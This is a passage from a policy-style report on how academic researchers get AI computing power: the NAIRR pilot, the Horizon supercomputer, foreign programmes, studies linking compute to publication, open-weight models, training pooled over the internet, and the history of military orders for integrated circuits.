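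Most of the projects that NAIRR publicises can be done within these limits. Doctoral students at the University of Utah used the DeltaAI system in Illinois to test whether compressed language models, which need less hardware, remain accurate and trustworthy. In another project, KnotGym, researchers trained several AI systems to untie and reshape ropes in images. The systems did well on simple knots but did worse as the knots became more complex, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Both projects produced knowledge about AI that others can use, and neither team needed to build a frontier model.

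### The National AI Research Resource

Work on NAIRR began with a task force in 2020. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 gave it a further push, and NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. The first round supported 35 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The pilot pooled time on existing computers instead of building a new one. Government Technology reported that 14 federal agencies and 28 companies and other industry partners contributed resources or expertise. Voltage Park, a cloud company, offered a million hours on H100s, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That is equivalent to running about 114 of the chips for a year.

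NAIRR users received only a small share of the participating machines' capacity. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that the machines in the early pilot had the combined power of roughly 5,000 H100s. NAIRR projects were allocated only about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, which all the machines together could perform in ten days at top speed. The total allocation was about one three-hundredth of the compute that went into GPT-6 Astra.

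The hardware has improved only slightly since then. Five of the federally funded systems that Dahan and colleagues list have H100s or closely related chips, 1,360 in total, and these systems also serve other programmes. The other systems on the list mostly have older chips. In January 2026 the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were paused, while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still providing computing time. Researchers could also apply for credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

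The pilot's future was uncertain for most of its run. Congress had neither fully authorised nor funded a permanent resource as of June 2025, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, but NSF kept it going and is now making it permanent.

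On 1 September 2026 NSF announced a NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with TACC. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will run a single portal for finding and requesting resources, coordinate the providers, and train and support users. Its listed duties don't include buying computers, and $7 million a year wouldn't buy many. How much computing NAIRR can offer will still depend on what agencies and companies contribute.

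Bruch says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects, which is consistent with Bruch's figure if the rest were mostly courses. By either count, the pilot was adding around 30 teams a month, in a country with thousands of universities and colleges.

### Horizon and the other new machines

Horizon is by far the largest addition to this supply. It opened to early users on 17 November 2026 with 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and an NSF official called it the agency's largest investment ever in computing infrastructure, according to Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*. It ranks 24th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ranking is a poor guide to AI performance because it depends on 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind scientists use to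 simulate weather or molecules.

For AI, TACC advertises 20 exaFLOPS, or 20 × 10^18 operations per second, on 16-bit numbers. This is about twice what a normal training run could get, because it assumes sparsity, a trick that lets Nvidia's chips skip half of the multiplications in a calculation if half of the parameters are zeros in a regular pattern. Few developers train models that way. TACC's figure works out at 5 × 10^15 per chip, which matches Nvidia's specification for this chip family. According to a footnote on Nvidia's page for the successor, such figures assume sparsity unless otherwise stated. SemiAnalysis lists 2.5 × 10^15 per chip without sparsity, so Horizon's usable peak is about 10 exaFLOPS.

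DataCrunch's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 for AI Training and Inference* gives 0.989 × 10^15 for an H100 on the same basis, so the ratio is about 2.5 to one, as in Epoch AI's 8-bit comparison. Horizon as a whole is equivalent to about 10,100 H100s.

That is more than seven times the combined total of H100-class chips on the NAIRR list in January, but about 0.6% of the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using in December 2025. If TACC's 3,000 academic projects divided Horizon equally, each would have one and a third chips.

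TACC won't divide Horizon's time equally. Many of those projects need ordinary processors, which TACC will add to the machine in early 2027, and reviewers can give a few teams very large awards. A national machine of this size could support a serious academic training run if its managers were willing to turn many other people away. They have chosen limits that spread the time more widely, which is reasonable for a machine that also has to serve earthquake scientists and astronomers.

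The other new American machines differ mainly in who pays and who can apply:

- Nexus, at Georgia Tech, opened in October 2026 with $20 million from NSF. At least 90% of its capacity goes to researchers around the country through peer review, according to Georgia Tech (2026). An NSF programme called ACCESS, which allocates time on many university machines, handles the applications.
- Empire AI belongs to a $500 million consortium led by New York State, and serves researchers at universities in the state. Its $40 million Beta system came fully online in August with more than 300 projects already waiting, according to University at Buffalo's *Empire AI Beta now fully online* (2026). A larger permanent facility, Gamma, should be complete by the end of 2027.
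- Garnet, at the University of Illinois, will open in mid-2027. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, is paying for it with a grant of $334 million, according to NCSA (2026), the supercomputing centre that will run it. Researchers anywhere in the world will be able to use it. Johns Hopkins and the University of Chicago are providing further machines for the same network.

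In August, New York's governor called Beta the most powerful academic research computer in the country, and in November the University of Texas claimed a similar title for Horizon. Both claims may have been true at the time. The Schmidt grant, a single gift to one university, is a third larger than everything NSF's research-computing office spent in 2025.

### Europe, Britain and India

European governments have for years pooled their money to buy supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC. Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which give it more than twice Horizon's AI capacity. By the end of that year EuroHPC had selected 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that also provide staff, data and training. They serve start-ups and small companies as well as academics, whereas the American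 programmes are mostly for universities.

The European Union's planned gigafactories would be far bigger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were the kind Horizon uses, one gigafactory would have the computing power of about 250,000 H100s. That would be 25 times as much as Horizon, but only a seventh as much as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The plans also depend on private investors, who will want paying customers, so it isn't clear how much of the capacity academics would get.

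Britain's AI Research Resource is closer in scale to the American machines. Its main computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the H100's generation. That is about half of Horizon's capacity, for a much smaller research community. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. British funders are also looking at how to share out time across separate machines. One of their programmes paid for *FAIR-Compute*, a study in which Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed users and simulated different ways of allocating that time.

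India's government instead subsidises time on chips owned by private cloud companies, through its IndiaAI Mission. By late 2025 the mission had signed up about 38,000 chips of several types, which typically cost users 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. An H100 on the open market cost two to three times as much. The subsidy makes more capacity available quickly, because the government doesn't have to build anything, and start-ups can use it. But users still have to pay something, and the chips are spread across many separate data centres, so nobody could use all 38,000 together to train one large model.

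### What researchers publish with a few chips

Two recent studies have tried to measure how much computing power matters to academic success. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) conducted the first, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. They searched 34,828 papers that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024, and found 5,889 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. They used a language model to extract the hardware details from each paper, and also surveyed 229 authors about 312 papers.

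The median accepted paper used four GPUs, while the mean was 46 because a few papers used far more. Nearly half of the papers studied how finished models behave when they run, and 36% studied ways of adapting them. Only 13% dealt with pretraining, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common subject or tool. This pattern would appear if researchers chose questions that four GPUs can answer, but also if they found finished models more interesting.

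Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations. Total computing speed, which also reflects the quality of the chips, correlated more strongly. Speed was also associated with more papers, especially in industry. For one conference, the researchers could compare accepted papers with 613 that were rejected or withdrawn. The unsuccessful papers used less compute on average, but the two distributions looked very similar. The researchers' conclusion that more compute makes publication at top venues more likely seems too strong for that evidence.

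The hardware figures are shaky. Only 16.5% of the papers reported how many GPUs the authors used. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with what the author told them. In this group, 46% of authors said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, and 15% said they had used fewer. Some explained that the published number left out experiments that didn't make it into the paper. The authors were relying on memory, and they may not be typical, because they had responded to mailing lists and social media posts that offered a $20 gift card. The true median could well be higher than four GPUs.

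Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, used a larger sample from a narrower field. They collected 13,921 papers from three natural language processing conferences, held between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to identify the hardware used, after checking its accuracy against 400 papers that people had read. For the 5,360 papers in which they found both the type and number of GPUs, they multiplied the number by the chip's peak 16-bit speed to get what they call capability.

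Median capability rose 14-fold, from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is still equivalent to only one and a quarter H100s, or exactly four A100s, the previous generation of chip. The two studies therefore agree quite closely on how much computing power an ordinary project has.

Capability was much more concentrated than citations or awards. Between 2020 and 2023, the fifth of papers with the most capability had 84–90% of all capability each year, but only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards. Of these papers, 14.5% were in the top tenth for citations, compared with 9.1% of the rest, but the rest still made up most of the highly cited papers.

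Chen and colleagues then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, controlling for the conference, team size and number of institutions. Ten times as much capability was associated with a citation ranking 3.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Adding capability to the statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rankings. On a ranking that compares papers across a wider field, the effect was about a third as large and could have been zero.

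How much compute appears to matter depends on the measure. These numbers, which are based on rankings, make it look almost irrelevant, but when the researchers modelled the number of citations instead, ten times the capability went with 61% more expected citations. In a ranking, the most-cited paper is only slightly ahead of the second, whereas a few hugely influential papers have a large effect on citation counts. Compute may therefore do little for a typical paper and still raise the chance of an exceptional one. More compute doesn't ensure impact, as the study's title says, but the results don't show that compute is unimportant.

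Capability is also a poor measure of how much computing a project used. Eight GPUs that ran for an hour count the same as eight that ran for three months. A team that sends millions of requests to a commercial model may report no hardware at all, even though it uses a huge amount of another organisation's computing. In both studies, a well-equipped team may also do well for other reasons, such as famous supervisors or better students. Chen and colleagues adjusted for some of these, including the authors' earlier citations, and the estimate fell only slightly. They don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

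### The research that never starts

Both studies look almost entirely at papers that exist. A laboratory with four chips and a question that needs a thousand will usually pick another question, and the data won't include the one it dropped. Comparing within topics makes this problem worse. If a shortage of chips drove most academics out of research on pretraining, the few who remained might do as well as their peers in industry, and the statistical model would then estimate that compute had little effect.

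*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. It also cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% of researchers had no budget for cloud computing. Limited computing also constrains safety researchers outside the companies who want to study how a risky behaviour emerges during training, since the public can download the finished version of an open-weight model but seldom its intermediate stages.

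Allen and Taufer's article is an essay rather than an empirical study, and much of it consists of questions for other researchers. Its most useful point is that free machines aren't equally available to everyone. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the official category for the most research-intensive institutions, made up about 71% of the users of national academic computers and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Those universities also employ a large share of the people who do computational research, so the figures don't prove that reviewers favour them. They do suggest that free time hasn't been enough to bring in many people from elsewhere.

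One likely reason is that applying takes work. Somebody has to write the proposal, run the preliminary tests, move the data and adapt the software to an unfamiliar machine. Specialist staff can help at a large university, but the applicant at a small college may be a lecturer with a full teaching load. Short deadlines make this harder. The Department of Energy's $293 million call for AI projects under its Genesis Mission gave applicants about six weeks. Allen and Taufer also report that the share of proposals NSF funded fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 fiscal year, and a researcher without a grant may have no students or staff to use the computing time.

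Access for smaller institutions is also about to change, because NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. The programme has served more than 2,000 institutions, many of them through small requests that it approves quickly. The new NAIRR centre is still working out how its permanent service will operate. If NSF doesn't replace the quick route, researchers who need only a few hundred hours of computing time to get started will lose the most.

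The allocation programmes could provide better evidence on the missing research, because they know which proposals they rejected and how far they cut the requests they accepted. Horizon offers another test, because it has suddenly given some academic teams access to several times more computing power than before. If those teams move into pretraining and other subjects that need a lot of computing power over the next few years, a shortage of chips was probably holding them back. If they mostly run their old experiments faster, money, staff or data may matter more.

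## Open models and training spread over many sites

A research group that can't get hundreds of chips for months at a time can download a model someone else has trained, or pool its machines with other owners' and train one over the internet. The best downloadable models are only months behind the best commercial ones. Pooling also works, but on a far smaller scale. Covenant-72B, the largest of the pooled runs compared below, used about one two-thousandth as much compute as GPT-6 Astra.

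### What a downloaded model allows

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only some of its parameters (here 40 billion) for each token. This reduces the computation, but the computer still has to hold all 753 billion in memory. At one byte each, they require ten H100s, and renting all ten cost about $30 an hour in late 2026. Smaller models need much less memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

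Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to send data to its developer, and the developer can't alter or withdraw that copy. Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares the cost of a long simulated cyberattack that uses 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With two Chinese open-weight models, it cost about $46 (GLM-5.2) and $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro).

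The recipient can also fine-tune the model by training it a little further on examples of a particular task. Researchers can inspect it by recording the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, changing some of them and watching what happens. They can also distil it by training a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its answers to many questions. Distillation also works on closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, but the developer can limit what users see. Anyone with the weights can read the exact probability the model gives to every possible next token, and a smaller model learns more from these probabilities than from the answers alone.

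The recipient can't repeat the training. Z.ai hasn't disclosed GLM-5.2's training data or methods, so nobody outside the company can remove a set of documents, train again and measure the difference. Earlier checkpoints are rarely available either.

Downloading the model saves them an enormous amount of computation. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 × parameters × tokens: two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out the corrections. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. According to *GLM-5 Scales Up*, Z.ai trained the earlier GLM-5, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Horizon, the new academic machine in Texas, would need nearly four weeks to do the same if it ran nothing else and reached 30% of its peak speed.

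### A fully open project

Some projects publish their data and code as well as their weights. The most ambitious is currently Marin, which began at Stanford University in 2024. Marin releases its weights, intermediate checkpoints, data recipe and all its code, according to *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) by Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's engineers. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that on 5 November 2026 the team finished pretraining a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens.

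Outsiders could follow the loss, the discussions and the failed experiments while Stanford's Marin project was still training its 535-billion-parameter model. Before that run, the team trained four smaller models, with 1.6 to 27.7 billion parameters, to predict how the large one would behave. These used about 1% of the final run's compute and revealed abnormal parameter updates that might have ruined the large run, so the team changed the training method. The Chinese news site Huxiu describes this in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). A company that releases only weights would rarely reveal such a problem.

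Huxiu gives the planned total as 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. That is about 1/350 of the compute for GPT-6 Astra. The team used the 792 chips for roughly 80 days, which would have cost $10–15 million at autumn 2026 rental prices for B200s. The same run on Horizon would have needed a fifth of the machine for 40 consecutive maximum-length jobs.

Marin didn't have to pay that, because a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Lori Huang donated the computing. The project previously used chips lent by Google and for a long time had only one full-time employee. It now has ten, according to the *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). That is evidently enough people to train a large model in the open, but only if a donor supplies the machines.

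They also depend on other people's data. Held (2026), in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*, explains that Marin started from 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens, most of which came from a handful of laboratories. Data for post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, is harder to find. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, says that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning and that other new laboratories buy private datasets. Marin's previous model, Snowball, was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which were themselves behind the closed frontier. Full openness therefore currently means considerably lower performance.

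### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. The uncertainty range for one model is often about ten points wide, so the average is more informative than any single comparison.

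The lag is longer in cyber capabilities, the ability to find and exploit security flaws. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July AISI had estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as analysing an unfamiliar program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it matched a model almost seven months older. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

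A 2026 comparison covering 17 benchmarks put open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions aren't public, and four to six months behind on public ones. The gap is the number of months between the first closed model to pass a score threshold and the first open one, measured at a series of thresholds on each benchmark, often five percentage points apart. By this measure, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since.

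The most likely reason for the difference is that developers can practise on public tests, deliberately or not. Published questions end up in training data, and companies buy practice material for benchmarks where they are behind. Closed developers do this too, but the pattern suggests that open ones gain more from it. But there are fewer private tests, and some have been partly exposed. Testers who want to keep the questions secret also tend to run Chinese models through third-party hosts, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

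All these figures compare release dates, which also makes the open models look closer to the frontier than they are. *GLM-5.3*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. OpenAI and Anthropic are therefore likely to have much better models in-house than the ones in the comparison. For users choosing between available products, the gap may be about four months on familiar kinds of work and is probably closer to eight to ten months on unfamiliar work. The gap between the developers themselves is larger than that.

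Open models lag much further behind in training compute than in time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and that xAI used 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, although it labels the Grok figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out six and a half months later and scored about the same with roughly one-86th of the compute. This is an example of the access effect, but the reduction in compute is larger than the fourfold annual gain in efficiency estimated earlier would predict. Moonshot may have had better methods, or Grok 4 may have been an inefficient model for its size.

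### Who pays for the releases

The lag stays short only if somebody keeps paying for new training runs and giving away the results. Most of the companies that do so are Chinese. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that until mid-October 2026, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western one. Meta then released Muse Spark Open, and the American start-up Reflection introduced Beam. Lambert reckons the two models roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models.

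One explanation for the Chinese companies' success is that they distil American models. The newsletter Interconnects argues that this is not the main factor, at least for GLM-5.3. Z.ai built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and focused on reinforcement learning on more varied tasks. That takes practice environments and software for running them at scale, which a company can't copy from another model's answers. The newsletter gives more weight to quick releases, a narrower range of uses and skilled staff. It also mentions a growing trade in training data, with American data companies selling to Chinese laboratories. These are plausible judgements from a close observer, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much distillation contributes.

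Each release is also a separate commercial decision. Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It was free to wait longer or not publish them at all. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, users would keep the models they had already downloaded, since nobody can recall published weights. But open models' lag behind the frontier would grow by about a month every month unless Meta or someone else took over.

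### Training with less communication

Pooling machines would reduce this dependence, because the participants could train their own model. This is difficult because the copies of the model have to combine their corrections after every step, or they would become different models.

Training this way is impractical over home internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, for a 671-billion-parameter model and an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take eight days and the full run of about 235,000 steps would take 5,000 years. Reliability is another problem, because a step can't finish until every machine has sent its results. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues point out in *Agora* (2026) that the Llama 3 405B run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even in Meta's own data centre. Volunteers'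 computers drop out far more often.

A method called DiLoCo, which researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for many steps before it communicates. Suppose M sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each site m takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters, θ_m. It then sends only the overall change, and a coordinator averages the changes from all the sites:

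Δ = (1/M) × [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_M)]

The coordinator uses Δ to update θ, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates, and sends the new θ to every site. With H = 500, the sites exchange data 500 times less often, and the original researchers found only a small loss of performance.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because the averaged change improves the model less than corrections calculated from identical copies. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. Nobody has tried training across that many sites, so the sixfold figure is a rough extrapolation.

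Sites can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounded to two bits. Each participant stored what it had left out and added it to the next round. This compressed each message 146-fold, from 288 gigabytes to about two. Because participants also communicated only once every 30 steps, total traffic fell by a factor of more than 4,000.

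### The largest runs so far

Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could help train Covenant-72B, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. A scoring program tested whether each contribution improved the model, and a blockchain system rewarded useful work. Renting eight B200s cost $54–76 an hour in autumn 2026. With that hardware requirement and at most 20 contributors per round, the run resembled a partnership of small data-centre users more than a crowd of volunteers.

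The participants computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds communicating, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues assume upload speeds of up to 110 megabits per second, but two gigabytes would take over two minutes at that speed, so some connections were probably faster. The 94.5% figure doesn't account for any learning lost because the copies of the model drifted apart. The finished model scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam questions, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens. Beating Llama 2 with fewer tokens is a real achievement, although that model dates from 2023.

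Pluralis-8B comes closer to ordinary people pooling their computers. Its 330 contributed machines mostly had consumer graphics cards, which can't hold a whole model and its working data. Avraham and colleagues therefore divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine only one. They compressed the data passing between stages about 100-fold and routed work around machines that failed. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a conventional H100 cluster.

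The totals below for all but Marin and GPT-6 Astra come from the 6 × parameters × tokens rule.

| Training run | Machines | Active parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | GPT-6 Astra used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience 40B (2025) | Pooled over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 3,300 times as much |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Pooled over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2,000 times as much |
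| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pooled over the internet | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 36,000 times as much |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Donated cluster | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | 350 times as much |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Company's own run | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | 140 times as much |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Company's own run | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 9.4 × 10^26 | – |

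Consilience shows that a large training run can still produce a poor model. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous Research called its Consilience run the largest distributed pretraining run ever and promised to move "from provability to performance" as it turned to training several new models in parallel.

In December 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the compute used in pooled runs had been growing 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years. The runs in the table don't fit that forecast. Covenant-72B used only 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience, and the gap between pooled and frontier runs is no smaller than when Grok 4 was the largest known model.

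Epoch AI thinks the harder problem is finding enough machines, since engineers can probably reduce the traffic further. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is three times the total for GLM-5 but a 47th of the total for GPT-6 Astra. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's, perhaps $30 billion, could exceed Astra's total, but its organisers would have to offer participants a reward comparable to Bitcoin's payments.

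Universities already own many suitable chips, but connecting them is difficult. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) list mismatched chips, incompatible software versions and firewalls that block incoming connections as obstacles. In their design, each campus contacts a shared cloud server, so none has to open its firewall. They have tested it across several universities on models with up to about a billion parameters. The system is useful, but it is far from a substitute for a national supercomputer.

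Reinforcement learning may suit pooled machines better. Much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task, which computers can do separately with slightly outdated copies of the model. The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with attempts from more than 800 machines. But it trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster.

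The largest developers can use the same techniques and have far better connections. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team divided chips into groups that never wait for one another. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, sixteen independent groups spent 86% of their time on useful work, compared with 40% for one synchronised cluster that could drop its broken parts. Companies could also link data centres in different regions when no single site has enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical ten-gigawatt network of this kind, which could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. That run would use about 50 times as much compute as GPT-6 Astra's training and 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B's.

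## Integrated circuits: how military orders opened a civilian market

Open-model projects and pooled networks still need someone to pay for the computers. In the 1960s, the American armed forces and NASA, the civilian space agency, bought most of the early integrated circuits, the technology that led to today's AI chips. By 1967, other customers were buying more than half. Economists call this kind of civilian benefit a defence spillover, and this is the best-documented example in computing.

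An integrated circuit is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that contains transistors and other components already connected to each other. Before integrated circuits, manufacturers had to wire separate components together.

In the usual account, a buyer that badly needs light, reliable equipment pays a high price for a new device. Its orders give manufacturers practice, which lowers their costs until the price is low enough for civilians. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) gives this account, with the Air Force as the decisive buyer. The Air Force also credited itself in *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an Air Force Systems Command report on the technology as it stood in 1965. In the foreword, General Schriever attributes the technology's birth and growth largely to wise policy and good management in his own department. MIT News reports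 that the writer Charles Fishman instead credits MIT, NASA and the race to the Moon, which he says "laid the very foundation of the digital revolution". The Air Force and NASA mattered as customers at different times, and neither paid for the original inventions.

### Who paid for the inventions

Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947 while looking for better switches for telephone exchanges. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that Bell feared the military would classify the device, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement.

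The armed forces needed more reliable electronics. A 1952 study found that vacuum tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors were more reliable, but by the late 1950s military equipment contained so many components that the connections between them had become a serious cause of failure. Each service backed a different remedy. The Army spent $26 million on small stackable modules, and the Navy worked on depositing components as thin films. The Air Force funded "molecular electronics", a vaguer plan to make a single block of material function as a whole circuit.

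The integrated circuit was developed outside these programmes. Jack Kilby joined Texas Instruments in 1958 to work on the Army's modules, decided they were a dead end, and built a circuit out of semiconductor material alone. Slomovic says Kilby did this without government funding, although he knew the military was interested. Kilby's circuit still needed wires attached by hand. In 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor worked out how to lay down the connections as a metal pattern on the chip's surface, which made mass production practical. Even Air Force Systems Command acknowledges that Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support.

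Soon afterwards, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make silicon circuits. Noyce wrote in 1964 that an initial government outlay of about $2 million had grown into some $100 million of research and development, much of it funded by companies themselves. Sales of integrated circuits had totalled only about $20 million by the end of 1963, so companies were investing heavily while the market was still very small.

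They expected much of that market to be military. Noyce thought military and space customers might still be taking 55% of output in 1970. His estimate was too high, but it helps explain why a private company would spend so much. The prospect of large orders probably did more for research than the government's own research programmes did.

### Apollo and Minuteman II

MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory had to design a guidance computer for the Apollo spacecraft that would fit into two cubic feet. Eldon Hall, the engineer in charge, had already tried Kilby's circuits. In 1959 the Navy paid $1,000 each for 64 of them for a missile project, but Texas Instruments took until 1962 to deliver. That year Fairchild filled an order for 100 of its circuits within days, at $43.50 each (Laws, 2019, *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon*). Hall then persuaded NASA to let him build the whole computer with Fairchild's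 circuits.

Each computer needed about 4,100 circuits. For the logic, Hall used a single type of gate, a simple circuit that combines several input signals into one output. More specialised circuits would have done some jobs better, but using only one type let the laboratory test huge numbers of identical parts and predict the failure rate with more confidence. By late 1965 its tests had run for more than 50 million hours without a failure, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). Companies considering the new parts for their own products could rely on the same evidence.

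The orders also exposed a manufacturing problem. Fairchild could supply small batches, but too few of its chips worked to meet Apollo's demand. One step in the process kept the silicon in a very hot furnace for many hours, which damaged the crystal. A technician suggested growing layers of silicon on the surface, a method already used for transistors. This increased the share of working chips more than 25-fold. Fairchild went on to supply most of the nearly 200,000 circuits for the first version of the computer, at an average of $20 to $30 each.

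The Air Force wanted its Minuteman missile to have more range without reducing the payload. New engines would have been expensive, so the designers cut the weight of the electronics. In 1962 Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for the improved missile, Minuteman II, and two other companies developed more. The Computer History Museum's *1962* describes Apollo as the largest user of integrated circuits through 1965 and says that Minuteman had overtaken it by 1965, so Minuteman probably took the lead during that year.

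The amounts spent fit this sequence. At the prices Laws gives, all the circuits for the first version of the Apollo computer cost $4–6 million. Minuteman II's guidance contractor bought $16 million worth in 1965 alone, according to Electronics World. That was only a fifth of all shipments that year. The rest of the government's purchases went to many smaller projects, such as naval aircraft and battlefield data systems for the Marines.

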